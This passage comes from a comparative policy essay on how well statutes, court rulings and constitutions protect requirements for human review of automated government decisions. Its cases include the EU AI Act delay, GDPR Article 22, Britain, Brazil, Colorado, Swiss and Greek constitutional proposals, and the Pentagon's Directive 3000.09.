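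Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that built the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation (possibly a public agency) that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

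Neither article generally requires a human to make the decision. A benefits agency could let software refuse claims as long as a trained official could step in, which makes the official a switch in Baum and Laux's sense. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which makes their check a gate. But EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum work from this two-person check on the ground that it is disproportionate.

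### Eight months to win a delay

The Commission proposed postponing these duties on 19 November 2025, mainly because technical standards were late. Parliament and Council negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties were due.

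| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The delay for Annex III is 487 days, one day shorter than the one OMB gave US agencies in M-25-21. OMB only had to issue a memo, while the Commission needed 250 days, a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. If the process had taken another week, the duties would have started to apply as written, so the statute put the time pressure on those who wanted to relax them.

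It also gave the Parliament something to bargain with. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) credits the Parliament with adding a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Another firm, Cooley, reports that legislators rejected a Commission plan to stop registering systems that their providers had judged not to be high-risk. Legislators also chose fixed start dates, where the Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the standards.

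The European Union left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. Its bans on certain uses of AI and its rules for general-purpose models already applied, and most transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, kept their date of 2 August 2026. But legislators weakened one duty already in force. Organisations no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, only to take measures that support their learning. Article 26 still sets a stricter standard for people who oversee high-risk systems, as Lewis Silkin points out, although that standard will not apply until the new dates.

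The Commission also gained the power to limit Article 14 for AI in products where other EU safety law protects people at least as well. The Parliament or the Council can block each use within three months. The power does not cover systems that are high-risk only because Annex III lists their use, so it does not affect most government decisions.

Industry and some member states had pressed for more time. In a January 2026 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities were uneasy about postponing core protections and wanted any delay to be as short as possible. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, opposed the Commission's wider package as a rollback of fundamental rights.

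The lack of standards is a weaker reason for delaying Article 26 than for delaying Article 14, because an agency needs no standard to pick a competent official and give that person authority over the result. Legislators could have postponed Article 14's design duty and let Article 26's staffing duty start on time. The best objection is that an official can do little with software that its supplier has not yet made possible to oversee, though an official with authority could at least refuse to follow its output.

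### What public authorities gained

The ministers who approved the delay in the Council were voting on when their own governments' duties would begin, because those governments run many of the police forces, asylum offices and benefits agencies that Article 26 will bind. This makes the Council a less independent check on the executive than a legislature whose members run no agencies. The vote does not show bad faith, though, since the standards were late.

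Public authorities also get a longer delay than the new dates alone would give them, because systems already on the market have a later deadline. Suppose a supplier first sold a program for ranking benefit claims in September 2026. Under the original dates, the supplier and any agency using the program would have had to follow Articles 14 and 26 from the first day. Under the new dates, the program counts as an existing system because it reached the market before 2 December 2027. Unless its design changes significantly, the supplier and the agency have until 2 August 2030 to comply, a delay of almost four years instead of 16 months.

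The August 2030 deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities covers only existing systems and was already in the original act, although Cooley lists it as new and applying to all such systems. Legislators changed the cut-off for counting as an existing system, so more systems now qualify. An authority that adopts a system first sold in 2028 does not get the extension to 2030.

The rules are even looser for private users. An existing system that is not meant for public authorities never has to comply unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so the supplier can keep selling new copies. Most AI software changes often, which should limit the exemption's effect, but for some systems the postponement will be permanent.

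### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 already applies, and it is closer to a true human-decision requirement. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A 1995 EU directive contained an earlier version, so this protection has lasted in some form for three decades.

The article has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Under the third, the authorising law must contain "suitable" safeguards, but the article does not require them to include human intervention.

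Governments mostly rely on the third exception. Germany, for example, has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017 where a legal provision permits them and the official would have had no discretion. National lawmakers can therefore let software make a class of decisions without amending the GDPR. An agency cannot do so merely by changing its own instructions to staff, so people have more protection than under OMB's memos.

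The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves another gap, because an agency can add an official who approves whatever the program recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing an automated score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on that score. The US personnel office takes the opposite approach in its advice on hiring tools.

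On the day it proposed the AI Act delay, the Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 in a separate bill. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a list of conditions under which an organisation may automate one. It would also let a company use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The bill had apparently not become law by early December 2026. Until the AI Act's duties begin, a claimant refused by software alone can therefore still use Article 22, but one refused by an official who followed the software's advice may have no equivalent protection.

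### Britain: the same rule with fewer veto players

While Britain belonged to the EU, its government could not change Article 22 without the support of other member states and the EU institutions. After Brexit, the GDPR's text stayed in force as domestic law, which Parliament can amend by an ordinary Act.

Both the Conservatives and Labour wanted to relax the article, so the change of government in 2024 did not stop the effort. A Conservative government introduced a bill to do so in 2022, and a later version lapsed when the prime minister called the 2024 election. Labour introduced a similar bill within four months of taking office, and it became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

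The Act replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A public body used to need one of the three exceptions before it could leave a significant decision to software. It may now automate most such decisions if it tells people about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and provides human intervention on request. In Baum and Laux's terms, Britain has mostly given up a "gate" and kept a "switch". Tighter limits remain for health records and other special category data, which should protect many disability claimants.

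Ministers can also change which decisions the new rules cover. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and Article 22D lets the secretary of state specify by regulation what does and does not count as such involvement. If a regulation counted an official who spends thirty seconds on a summary of the file as meaningfully involved, decisions made that way would no longer be solely automated, and claimants would lose the safeguards, including the right to human intervention. A minister could also use the power to specify that such a brief check is not meaningful involvement.

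Both Houses of Parliament must approve these regulations but cannot amend them, and the House of Commons last voted down a regulation of any kind in 1979. Pressure from abroad may be a better check. The EU lets personal data flow freely to Britain only while the Commission considers British protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, so a minister who made the safeguards ineffective would put that arrangement at risk.

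Putting the requirement in a statute helped somewhat in Britain. Changing it took three years of debate under two governments, and a right to human intervention survived. But a British government normally controls a majority in the Commons, so a statute restrains it much less than it would an American president.

### Brazil: a decree and a veto

Brazil's general data protection law (LGPD) drew heavily on the GDPR. Article 20 let people request a review "by a natural person" of any decision that affected their interests and was based solely on automated processing. President Michel Temer signed the law in August 2018.

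On 27 December, days before leaving office, Temer removed the words "by a natural person". He did so through a provisional measure, a decree that has the force of a statute as soon as the president issues it but lapses unless Congress converts it into law within a few months. The measure was mainly meant to set up a national data protection authority, and removing human review was a small part of it.

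Congress tried to restore the human reviewer when it converted the measure into law in 2019, adding a paragraph that required a natural person to carry out the review. The new authority was to set the details, taking account of an organisation's size and how much data it handled. President Jair Bolsonaro signed the rest of the law in July but vetoed that paragraph. He said universal human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would harm the supply of credit. Congress failed to override the veto, which would have taken the votes of 257 deputies and 41 senators.

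The drafting made the veto easier. A Brazilian president may veto part of a bill but must strike out a whole article, paragraph or item, not single words. Because Congress put the requirement for a human reviewer in a separate paragraph, Bolsonaro could remove it and keep the popular right to a review. If Congress had written the requirement into the main sentence of Article 20, he would probably have had to accept it or veto the entire sentence.

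Brazilians can still request a review, but another program may carry it out. The original requirement never applied, because the LGPD took effect only in September 2020.

The article was in a statute throughout, yet one president rewrote it by decree and the next removed Congress's correction. An American president can do neither to a federal statute, because the Constitution requires the president to sign or veto a bill as a whole. A statute therefore protects a requirement much better in some countries than in others, depending on how much legislative power the executive has.

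### Colorado: a better definition and a larger loophole

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required those who used high-risk AI in important decisions to let people appeal an adverse result. The appeal had to allow human review "if technically feasible", unless an appeal was not in the person's best interest, for example because a delay might endanger their life. Legislators later postponed the law's effective date from February 2026 to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

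Colorado replaced the 2024 act in under two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that a senator introduced the new bill on 1 May 2026, the Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the 2024 act was due to start. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the 2024 act will never take effect.

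The replacement law kept human review and defined it better. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) requires the reviewer to have the authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence, know the main factors behind the system's output and not simply default to that output. An official who reads only the software's summary would not meet these requirements. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the user of the software must also tell people what part the system played and how to ask for human review. OMB dropped this kind of notice from its rules for federal agencies.

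The new loophole is that people get this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The old qualification, technical feasibility, would rarely have excused anybody, because a person can nearly always read a file. Cost is a much easier excuse, since a company that refuses 100,000 applications a year could say it cannot afford the reviewers. The people most exposed to mass automation could therefore have the weakest claim to a human reviewer. The attorney general must adopt rules to clarify the right by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect.

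It is less clear how far the act binds the government itself. It covers decisions on public benefits and essential government services, but it places the duty on "a person doing business in Colorado". That description fits a contractor that runs eligibility software for the state better than the state agency itself. "Commercially reasonable" is also an odd test for a noncommercial agency.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, as with its predecessor. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a violator 60 days to fix the problem before suing. A claimant who asks for a human and gets no answer cannot sue under the act. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* also objects that many of the industries likely to automate such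 decisions are exempt.

Enforcement may be light at first. The attorney general's office published draft rules in October 2026 and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that this promise does not bind the office later and asks for a delay of at least twelve months. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules in the same consultation.

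### Federal pressure on state laws

Colorado's legislators also faced pressure from the federal government. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening states with the loss of some broadband funding. An executive order cannot override a state statute, but lawsuits and federal legislation can. The AI company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked the act's enforcement on 27 April 2026. The new bill appeared four days later. The same lawsuit could delay the replacement act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

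It is unclear how much this pressure mattered. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, and says the federal campaign and the EU's agreement of May 2026 reflected the same worries. The EU deal cannot have caused the bill, since a senator had introduced it six days earlier, though the Commission's proposal had been public for months. Polis also needed little persuading, since, as EPIC points out, he had supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

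The Trump administration objected mostly to the rules against "algorithmic discrimination" in Colorado's 2024 act, not to human review. That may be why legislators kept the right to human review when they replaced the act, while removing so much else, including the duty to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 still singled out the discrimination rules, two months after Colorado had repealed them.

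Bills in Congress could go further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House proposal by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. For three years, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A rule about who must review a benefit refusal would probably survive, because it concerns the use of AI rather than its development. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. Its effect on human review would depend on how broadly Congress defined those laws.

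State rules that bind only the state's own officials are safer from federal override. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot forbid state legislatures from passing a law, and that federal law overrides state law only by regulating private actors. Congress could therefore exempt a company from Colorado's act, but it would struggle to make Virginia let its judges leave bail decisions to software. It could still attach conditions to federal grants, which states often find hard to refuse.

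### Undone by the leaders who signed them

A successor from the other party undid Biden's directives, but the American and Brazilian statutes were soon changed by the same leaders who had signed them. Hochul signed New York's human-review rule and later its removal. Polis signed Colorado's original act and the one that changed it. Temer signed Brazil's right to human review, then removed the requirement that a person do the review.

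| Requirement | Enacted | Originally due to apply | First change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, LGPD Article 20 | August 2018 | February 2020 | December 2018 |
| New York, LOADinG Act | December 2024 | December 2025 | February 2025 |
| Colorado, 2024 AI act | May 2024 | February 2026 | August 2025 |
| EU, AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | June 2024 | August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Britain, GDPR Article 22 | April 2016, as EU law | May 2018 | June 2025 |

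Only the British rule had applied to anyone before it changed. Legislators usually leave time between enactment and application so that organisations can prepare. During that time, companies and agencies can already estimate what compliance will cost, but no claimant has yet won a case because a human looked at the file. In Levinson and Sachs's account, Social Security lasted because it created a group with benefits to defend. This suggests that a right is vulnerable before it applies, because it has no beneficiaries yet to defend it.

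Research on how long statutes last mostly covers later stages. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, studied when Congress amends major laws and found that it amended them more often if they had passed under divided government. Jordan Ragusa's *The Lifecycle of Public Policy* (2010) used event-history analysis, a method like Thrower's, to study repeals of landmark laws between 1951 and 2006. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, followed every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were in more danger once Congress's partisan make-up had moved away from that of the Congress that created them.

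That last finding fits these cases badly. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in Colorado in 2024 and 2026, and in New York throughout. Studies of this kind would also count Colorado's act as no longer in force, although its right to human review survived, and they might treat the EU's delay as just another amendment.

This selection also consists of rules that ran into trouble, so it is weak evidence of how often statutes fail. Article 22 has applied in the EU since 2018 without amendment, longer than any of Biden's directives lasted.

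Putting the requirements in statute protected them most in the EU, where it kept the text intact and nearly prevented the delay from passing in time. In Britain, it slowed the change and may have helped to save a right to human intervention. It did very little in Brazil, where the president could legislate by decree. In Colorado, it made lawmakers act in public but did not otherwise hinder them. A higher voting threshold would not have helped, because 97% of senators and 88% of representatives voted for the replacement.

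Drafters could shorten the dangerous period by making the human review requirement apply immediately and giving organisations longer to meet the duties that need technical preparation. Crenshaw suggests similar staged dates for Colorado as a fallback if the attorney general will not delay everything, with meaningful human review among the first duties to apply.

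## Do constitutions hold better?

Constitutional requirements for human decisions are rare, and courts have created more of them than constitution drafters have. No national constitution appears to explicitly require that a person, not a machine, make government decisions. A constitution can still have that effect if it creates offices that only a person can hold, or if a court concludes that the government cannot respect a broader right, such as privacy, unless a person checks the computer's result. The few rulings that require such a check have held so far, the oldest since 2017, but a party that controls both the courts and enough votes to amend the constitution can remove almost any requirement.

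### Express clauses

Swiss cantons, which have their own constitutions, have come closest to an express clause. Alexis Roussel, a former president of the Swiss Pirate Party, has long campaigned for a right to "digital integrity" alongside the existing rights to physical and mental integrity. Voters added it to the constitutions of Geneva in June 2023 and Neuchâtel in November 2024, with over 90% in favour in both votes, according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*. The Canton de Neuchâtel counted 40,817 votes for and 3,789 against, on a turnout of 32.8%.

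Neither clause covers who must make a decision. Article 21A of Geneva's constitution gives people a right to protection against misuse of their data, a right to be forgotten and a right to a life offline ("le droit à une vie hors ligne") (Grand Conseil de Genève, *Loi constitutionnelle modifiant la constitution de la République et canton de Genève*, 2022). The last should keep a counter open for people who do not want to use a website, but the clerk there could type their claim into a program that decides it.

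The Pirate Party's proposal for Zurich did address automated decisions, demanding a right "not to be judged by a machine", with no exceptions. The cantonal government objected that existing law was sufficient and that limiting automation would be expensive. A committee of the cantonal parliament then drafted a softer alternative. Under the Kantonsrat Zürich's *Antrag der Kommission für Staat und Gemeinden vom 11. April 2025* (2025), decisions restricting constitutional rights would be made "as a rule by a natural person and not solely by an algorithm". "As a rule" allows exceptions, and "solely" leaves the same gap as it does in Article 22 of the GDPR.

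On 30 November 2025, 74.6% of Zurich voters rejected the initiative and 55.6% rejected the alternative, according to the University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025). Both packages contained other rights, including one against constant surveillance, so the result does not measure opinion on human decisions alone. Still, Zurich's rejected initiative would have restricted what the administration could automate, whereas Geneva's clause largely grouped together existing protections.

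A victory in Zurich would also have protected the rule less than the word "constitution" suggests, because a simple majority of voters can amend a cantonal constitution. But the government could not have dropped the requirement without voters' approval.

Greece is debating an AI clause for its national constitution. The governing party, New Democracy, proposed in its *Αιτιολογική Έκθεση* (explanatory report) of June 2026 that AI "must serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society". A court would struggle to read those words as requiring a human decision. A minister could argue that software serves both aims if it decides benefit claims in minutes instead of months. An opinion piece in the Greek newspaper To Vima warned that talk of adding AI to the constitution risked being a gesture toward progress without a legal commitment.

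Greek constitutional amendments must pass two successive parliaments, as AP's *Greece, Birthplace of Democracy, Seeks to Put Humanity Ahead of AI* (2026) notes, and one of the two must approve them with at least 180 of its 300 votes. The opposition parties refused their consent. Most provisions received 158 to 161 votes in July, according to News.gr's *Στην επόμενη Βουλή θα κριθεί η τύχη της Αναθεώρησης του Συντάγματος* (2026), and LiFO's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) reports that none reached 180 in the final vote on 16 September. The next parliament will therefore need 180 votes to pass them. Mareta's *Greece is revising its constitution* (2026) criticises the revision for merely serving the governing party's programme and advancing with the help of far-right MPs. If so, the higher threshold is a useful check, but it would block a well-drafted clause on human decisions just as easily.

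Courts can give a vague clause force later. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that science and technology serve people and that the law protect brain activity. In 2023, its Supreme Court relied partly on that amendment when it ordered Emotiv, an American maker of headsets that record brain signals, to delete a former senator's data. Swissinfo reports that Alexander Barclay, who helped draft Geneva's clause, similarly expects judges to work out what "digital integrity" means.

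### Offices that assume a person

The US Constitution has no clause on machines, but its drafters plainly had people in mind. The president must be a "natural born Citizen" at least 35 years old. Federal judges hold office "during good Behaviour" and receive a salary that Congress may not cut. Presidential electors meet and vote by ballot, and officers swear an oath. The rights to a jury and to due process also imply that a person hears the case.

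These provisions make it very hard to argue that Congress could give a program a seat on a federal court. But they do not settle how much of the work a judge must do personally, because a judge who signs whatever a program drafts still has a salary and life tenure.

For agencies, the best constitutional argument for requiring human decisions comes from the Appointments Clause, which controls how "Officers of the United States" get their jobs. The Supreme Court treats someone as an officer if they hold a continuing position and exercise "significant authority". A program whose denials of disability claims are final arguably exercises such authority, and nobody has appointed it. The government would reply that the head of the agency makes the decision and merely uses the program as a tool.

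*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) suggests that even winning this argument might not achieve much. Administrative patent judges, who are appointed by a cabinet secretary, could cancel patents, and no superior in the executive could reverse them. The Court held that this was too much power for such officials. It let the Senate-confirmed director of the patent office review their decisions, but did not require the director to review every one. Applied to software, the same solution would give a senior official the power to step in, which is a switch in Baum and Laux's sense.

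Older cases show how hard it would be to enforce anything stricter. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a secretary of agriculture had set prices for livestock dealers, allegedly without looking at the evidence. The statute required a full hearing, and the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", although subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence first. But when the dispute returned in 1941, the Court held that the dealers' lawyers should not have been allowed to question the secretary about how he reached his decision. Since then, a claimant has generally needed strong evidence of bad faith to ask such questions. Someone who suspects that an official approved a program's refusal without reading it would therefore struggle to prove it.

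No US court appears to have ruled on whether the Constitution forbids a government from letting software make such decisions alone. The Wisconsin Supreme Court came fairly close in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which allowed judges to consider computer-generated risk scores but not to treat them as the determining factor in a sentence.

In decision T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning. A judge had put questions to ChatGPT in a case about whether an insurer must pay for an autistic child's treatment, and quoted the answers in the ruling. The Constitutional Court found no violation because the judge had reached a decision before consulting ChatGPT. The rule is clear, but applying it depends on knowing which came first.

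### Rights that courts read as requiring a person

In France, more than sixty senators asked the Constitutional Council in 2018 to review a bill that let agencies make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The Council upheld it in decision 2018-765 DC because of its safeguards. An agency had to explain the algorithm's main rules on request and could not use sensitive data, such as health records. If the person appealed to the agency, the agency could not decide the appeal by algorithm alone.

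The Council also held that an agency must understand its algorithm well enough to explain in detail how it treated the person concerned. An agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. This excludes systems that keep learning in use without that oversight. The ruling might still permit a model that a supplier trains once and then leaves unchanged, but only if the agency can explain its results. That condition is a serious obstacle to using a large neural network.

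Under the French ruling, a human has to be involved only when the person appeals. The EU Court of Justice has gone further in cases on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines pass to governments so that computers can look for possible terrorists and serious criminals. In *Opinion 1/15* (2017), the Court held that the EU could not conclude its draft agreement with Canada on this data in the agreement's existing form. The Court was concerned partly because automated checks have a significant margin of error, so it relied on a provision in the draft that required a person to re-examine each match individually before the authorities took any measure against the passenger.

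The second case, C-817/19 (2022), concerned the EU's own directive on passenger data. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, had challenged the Belgian law that implemented it. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks to be false matches. It upheld the directive, but only on a narrow reading. Staff must review every match by non-automated means before passing it on, follow objective criteria, and record their reasons. The authorities must prefer the staff's conclusion to the automated result when the two differ.

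That means a match can go no further unless the reviewer approves it. The Court also ruled out machine-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because people could not effectively challenge a match that nobody can explain.

In both cases, as in France, the text under review already required some human involvement, and judges treated that involvement as one reason the text was lawful. In C-470/21 (2024), the Court of Justice added a requirement for human involvement that was missing from the law. A French agency used internet addresses to identify people who had illegally shared films and music. The Court held that in some cases an independent body must approve the step that links a person to the works they shared. France's highest administrative court had asked whether that approval could be automated, and the Court answered that it could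 not be entirely automated, because weighing privacy against the need to investigate an offence requires a natural person.

### How a court's reading can change

Suppose the European Parliament and the Council deleted human review from the passenger-data directive. They could find the votes, as they did when they delayed the AI Act. But the Court based its reading on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same rank as the treaties, so a directive cannot change what it requires. A passenger or a campaign group could challenge the new directive in a national court, which would refer the question to the Court, and the Court would probably strike it down. To prevent this, governments would have to amend the Charter or the treaties, which requires the agreement of all 27 states.

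Somebody has to bring the case, and the unlawful version may apply for years before the Court rules. Even a government that loses may not change its law. Several member states kept laws requiring telecoms companies to store everyone's communications data long after the Court ruled against such laws in 2014 and 2016.

A large enough majority can also overrule the court by amending the constitution. In August 1993, the French Constitutional Council struck down part of an immigration law that limited asylum claims. By the end of November, the government had obtained a constitutional amendment, which required three-fifths of the votes in a joint session of parliament. The French rule on algorithms would be just as vulnerable if a government cared as much about overturning it.

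A court can also change its mind without a vote by the legislature. In 2020, the Court of Justice allowed governments to require blanket storage of internet addresses only to protect national security, fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security. In the 2024 file-sharing case, it allowed such storage for offences in general, if companies keep the data separate enough that it reveals little about people's private lives. Governments had argued for wider storage powers for a decade, and they gained some without an amendment to the Charter. In the United States, the constitutional right to abortion lasted 49 years before the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022.

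A later court could abandon the passenger-data ruling without openly overruling it, because the ruling rested partly on how often the computer was wrong. If one in a hundred of a new system's matches were false, instead of five in six, a government could argue that the ruling no longer applied. The argument about effective challenge would be harder to avoid, because a more accurate system is not necessarily easier to explain.

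### How long constitutions last

A clause ends with its constitution unless the next constitution repeats it. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, covers over 900 constitutional systems from some 200 past and present countries, beginning in 1789. They used survival analysis, as Thrower did for executive orders, to estimate the risk that a country would replace its constitution in a given year. The typical constitution lasted only about 19 years.

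Half of all constitutions survive to age 19. If the risk of ending were the same every year, which is a simplification, a constitution would have about a 3.6% risk each year and about an 86% chance of surviving a four-year presidential term. That is hardly permanent, but it is much better than an executive order's chance of surviving a change of party in the presidency. The 3.6% figure overstates the risk in an old democracy because the data include many countries with coups and civil wars.

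Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend, more detailed, and the product of a more inclusive process. The finding on amendment supports the argument for keeping rules flexible, because politicians who cannot amend an outdated constitution may eventually replace it. But it concerns how long whole constitutions last, and an easily amended one could survive for centuries after losing its clause on human decisions in the first decade.

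In a later article, *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Ginsburg and Melton question how much vote thresholds explain how often constitutions are amended. They argue that the usual indices of amendment difficulty are poor measures, and propose that countries also have an "amendment culture", a set of shared attitudes about whether changing the constitution is desirable. Their proxy for this culture was the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution. In their statistical comparison, that rate was a better predictor of how often the country amended its current constitution than the formal procedure was.

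Amending Germany's Basic Law takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, yet politicians have amended it more than 60 times since 1949. Japan also requires two-thirds of both chambers, and has never amended its 1947 constitution. The comparison is imperfect because Japan also requires a referendum. Past amendment rates may also reflect the constitution's length and detail, not only culture. Still, the study is a good reason not to judge durability by the number of votes required alone. A constitutional requirement for human decisions would be safer in a country where politicians rarely amend the constitution than in one where they amend it as readily as an ordinary statute.

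### Which rights governments respect

A clause can also remain in a constitution but be ignored. Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg studied this in *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), using data on constitutions worldwide, case studies and survey experiments. They compared what constitutions promised with measures of how governments behaved, and adjusted statistically for other differences between countries. Their 2016 article covered six political rights in 186 countries.

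Chilton and Versteeg found that rights people exercise through organisations, such as the right to form a union or a political party, were associated with better treatment in practice, while rights people mostly exercise alone, such as free expression or freedom from torture, generally were not. They attribute the difference to who defends the right. A union has members, money and a reason to fight when the government attacks unions, whereas a person the police have tortured may have none of these.

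A right to a human decision looks like the weaker kind, because it protects scattered claimants, as in New York. But none of these studies examined such a right, and their results are correlations. Governments that already tolerate unions may be more willing to write union rights into a constitution.

The passenger-data case suggests a partial remedy. Belgian law let a human rights organisation challenge the legislation without first finding a passenger who had been harmed by a false match. A drafter could likewise give unions, patients' groups or claimants' associations an express right to sue over missing human review, though they would still need a court willing to rule against the government.

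### When one party holds the amending majority

High thresholds protect a clause only while no single party can meet them. Hungary and El Salvador show what can happen when one does.

| Country | Votes needed to amend | Votes the governing side had |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 2010 | 258 of 386 | 263 |
| El Salvador, before January 2025 | A majority in one legislature, then two-thirds in the next | Enough in both |
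| El Salvador, July 2025 | 45 of 60 | 57 |
| Greece, 2026 | 180 of 300 in one of two successive parliaments | Usually 158 to 161 |

In Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz and its ally won about 53% of the party-list vote and 68% of the seats. A two-thirds vote in the single-chamber parliament was enough to amend the constitution, but a 1995 rule required four-fifths of members to approve the procedure for drafting a new one. Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to repeal the four-fifths rule, as Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele describe in *Disabling the Constitution* (2012). It could do so because the four-fifths requirement did not apply to the rule's own repeal. Posner and Vermeule's clause R guards against this kind of repeal.

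Hungary's parliament adopted a new constitution in April 2011 with almost no votes from outside the governing alliance. It had already limited the Constitutional Court's power over tax and budget laws after the court struck down a 98% retroactive tax on severance pay. In 2013, it wrote into the constitution several measures that the court had rejected, and declared that the court's rulings from before the new constitution no longer had force. A requirement for human decisions that rested on one of those rulings would have lost its basis, though the court could in principle have reached the same conclusion again.

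El Salvador's constitution contained a stronger barrier. One legislature had to approve an amendment and the next had to ratify it, so voters got a say in between. The constitution also prohibited any change to its provisions on alternation in the presidency. President Nayib Bukele's party got around both rules. In May 2021, the newly elected legislature dismissed the five judges of the constitutional chamber. Four months later, their replacements ruled that a president could serve a second consecutive term, which lawyers had long understood the constitution to forbid.

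In January 2025, El Salvador's legislators finished changing the procedure for amending the constitution, so that three-quarters of a single legislature could amend it at once. On 31 July, they voted 57 to 3 to allow unlimited presidential re-election and extend the presidential term from five years to six. They introduced, approved and ratified the change within a day, which is less time than the US federal government took to replace its memo on AI.

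Both governments cared far more about elections and courts than about human review of software, which neither was trying to remove. But El Salvador shows that control of the constitutional court can matter before a majority large enough to amend the constitution does. Bukele got a second term through the court's interpretation of the constitution, and the amendment came only when he wanted further terms.

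### Emergencies

Many constitutions and human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency, which is called derogation. Under Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may do so in a war or another emergency threatening the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The list of protections it may never suspend includes the ban on torture but not the rights to privacy and a fair trial, from which a court would most likely derive a requirement for human decisions.

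El Salvador declared a state of exception in March 2022, after gangs killed dozens of people in a weekend. The measure was meant to last 30 days, but the legislature renewed it every month for more than three years. It let police hold people for up to 15 days, instead of 72 hours, before bringing them to a judge. A 2023 law let courts try up to 900 defendants together. A human judge still formally decided those cases, but could not give much individual attention to each defendant in a trial that large.

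A government can expand surveillance in an emergency and still keep human review. In the passenger-data case, the Court of Justice accepted that a state facing a genuine terrorist threat could collect data on all flights within the EU for a limited time, but it did not relax the duty to have a person check each match. The drafters of a constitution could get the same result by adding human review to the list of rights that a government may not suspend, at least for decisions to detain someone or use force against them.

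## Does moving a rule from directive to statute bind the executive? Human judgment over weapons

The American rule that people must exercise judgment over the use of weapons began in 2012 as a Pentagon directive. Since 2023, Congress has passed three statutes that make the Pentagon report on how it changes, waives and applies the directive. In June 2026, a Senate committee voted to write the rule itself into law, but the bill had not been enacted by early December. Until it is, the Pentagon can weaken the rule but must tell Congress when it does.

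### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) in November 2012. The directive was set to expire in November 2022 unless the department reissued it or certified it as current within five years. The department reissued it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the update, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense.

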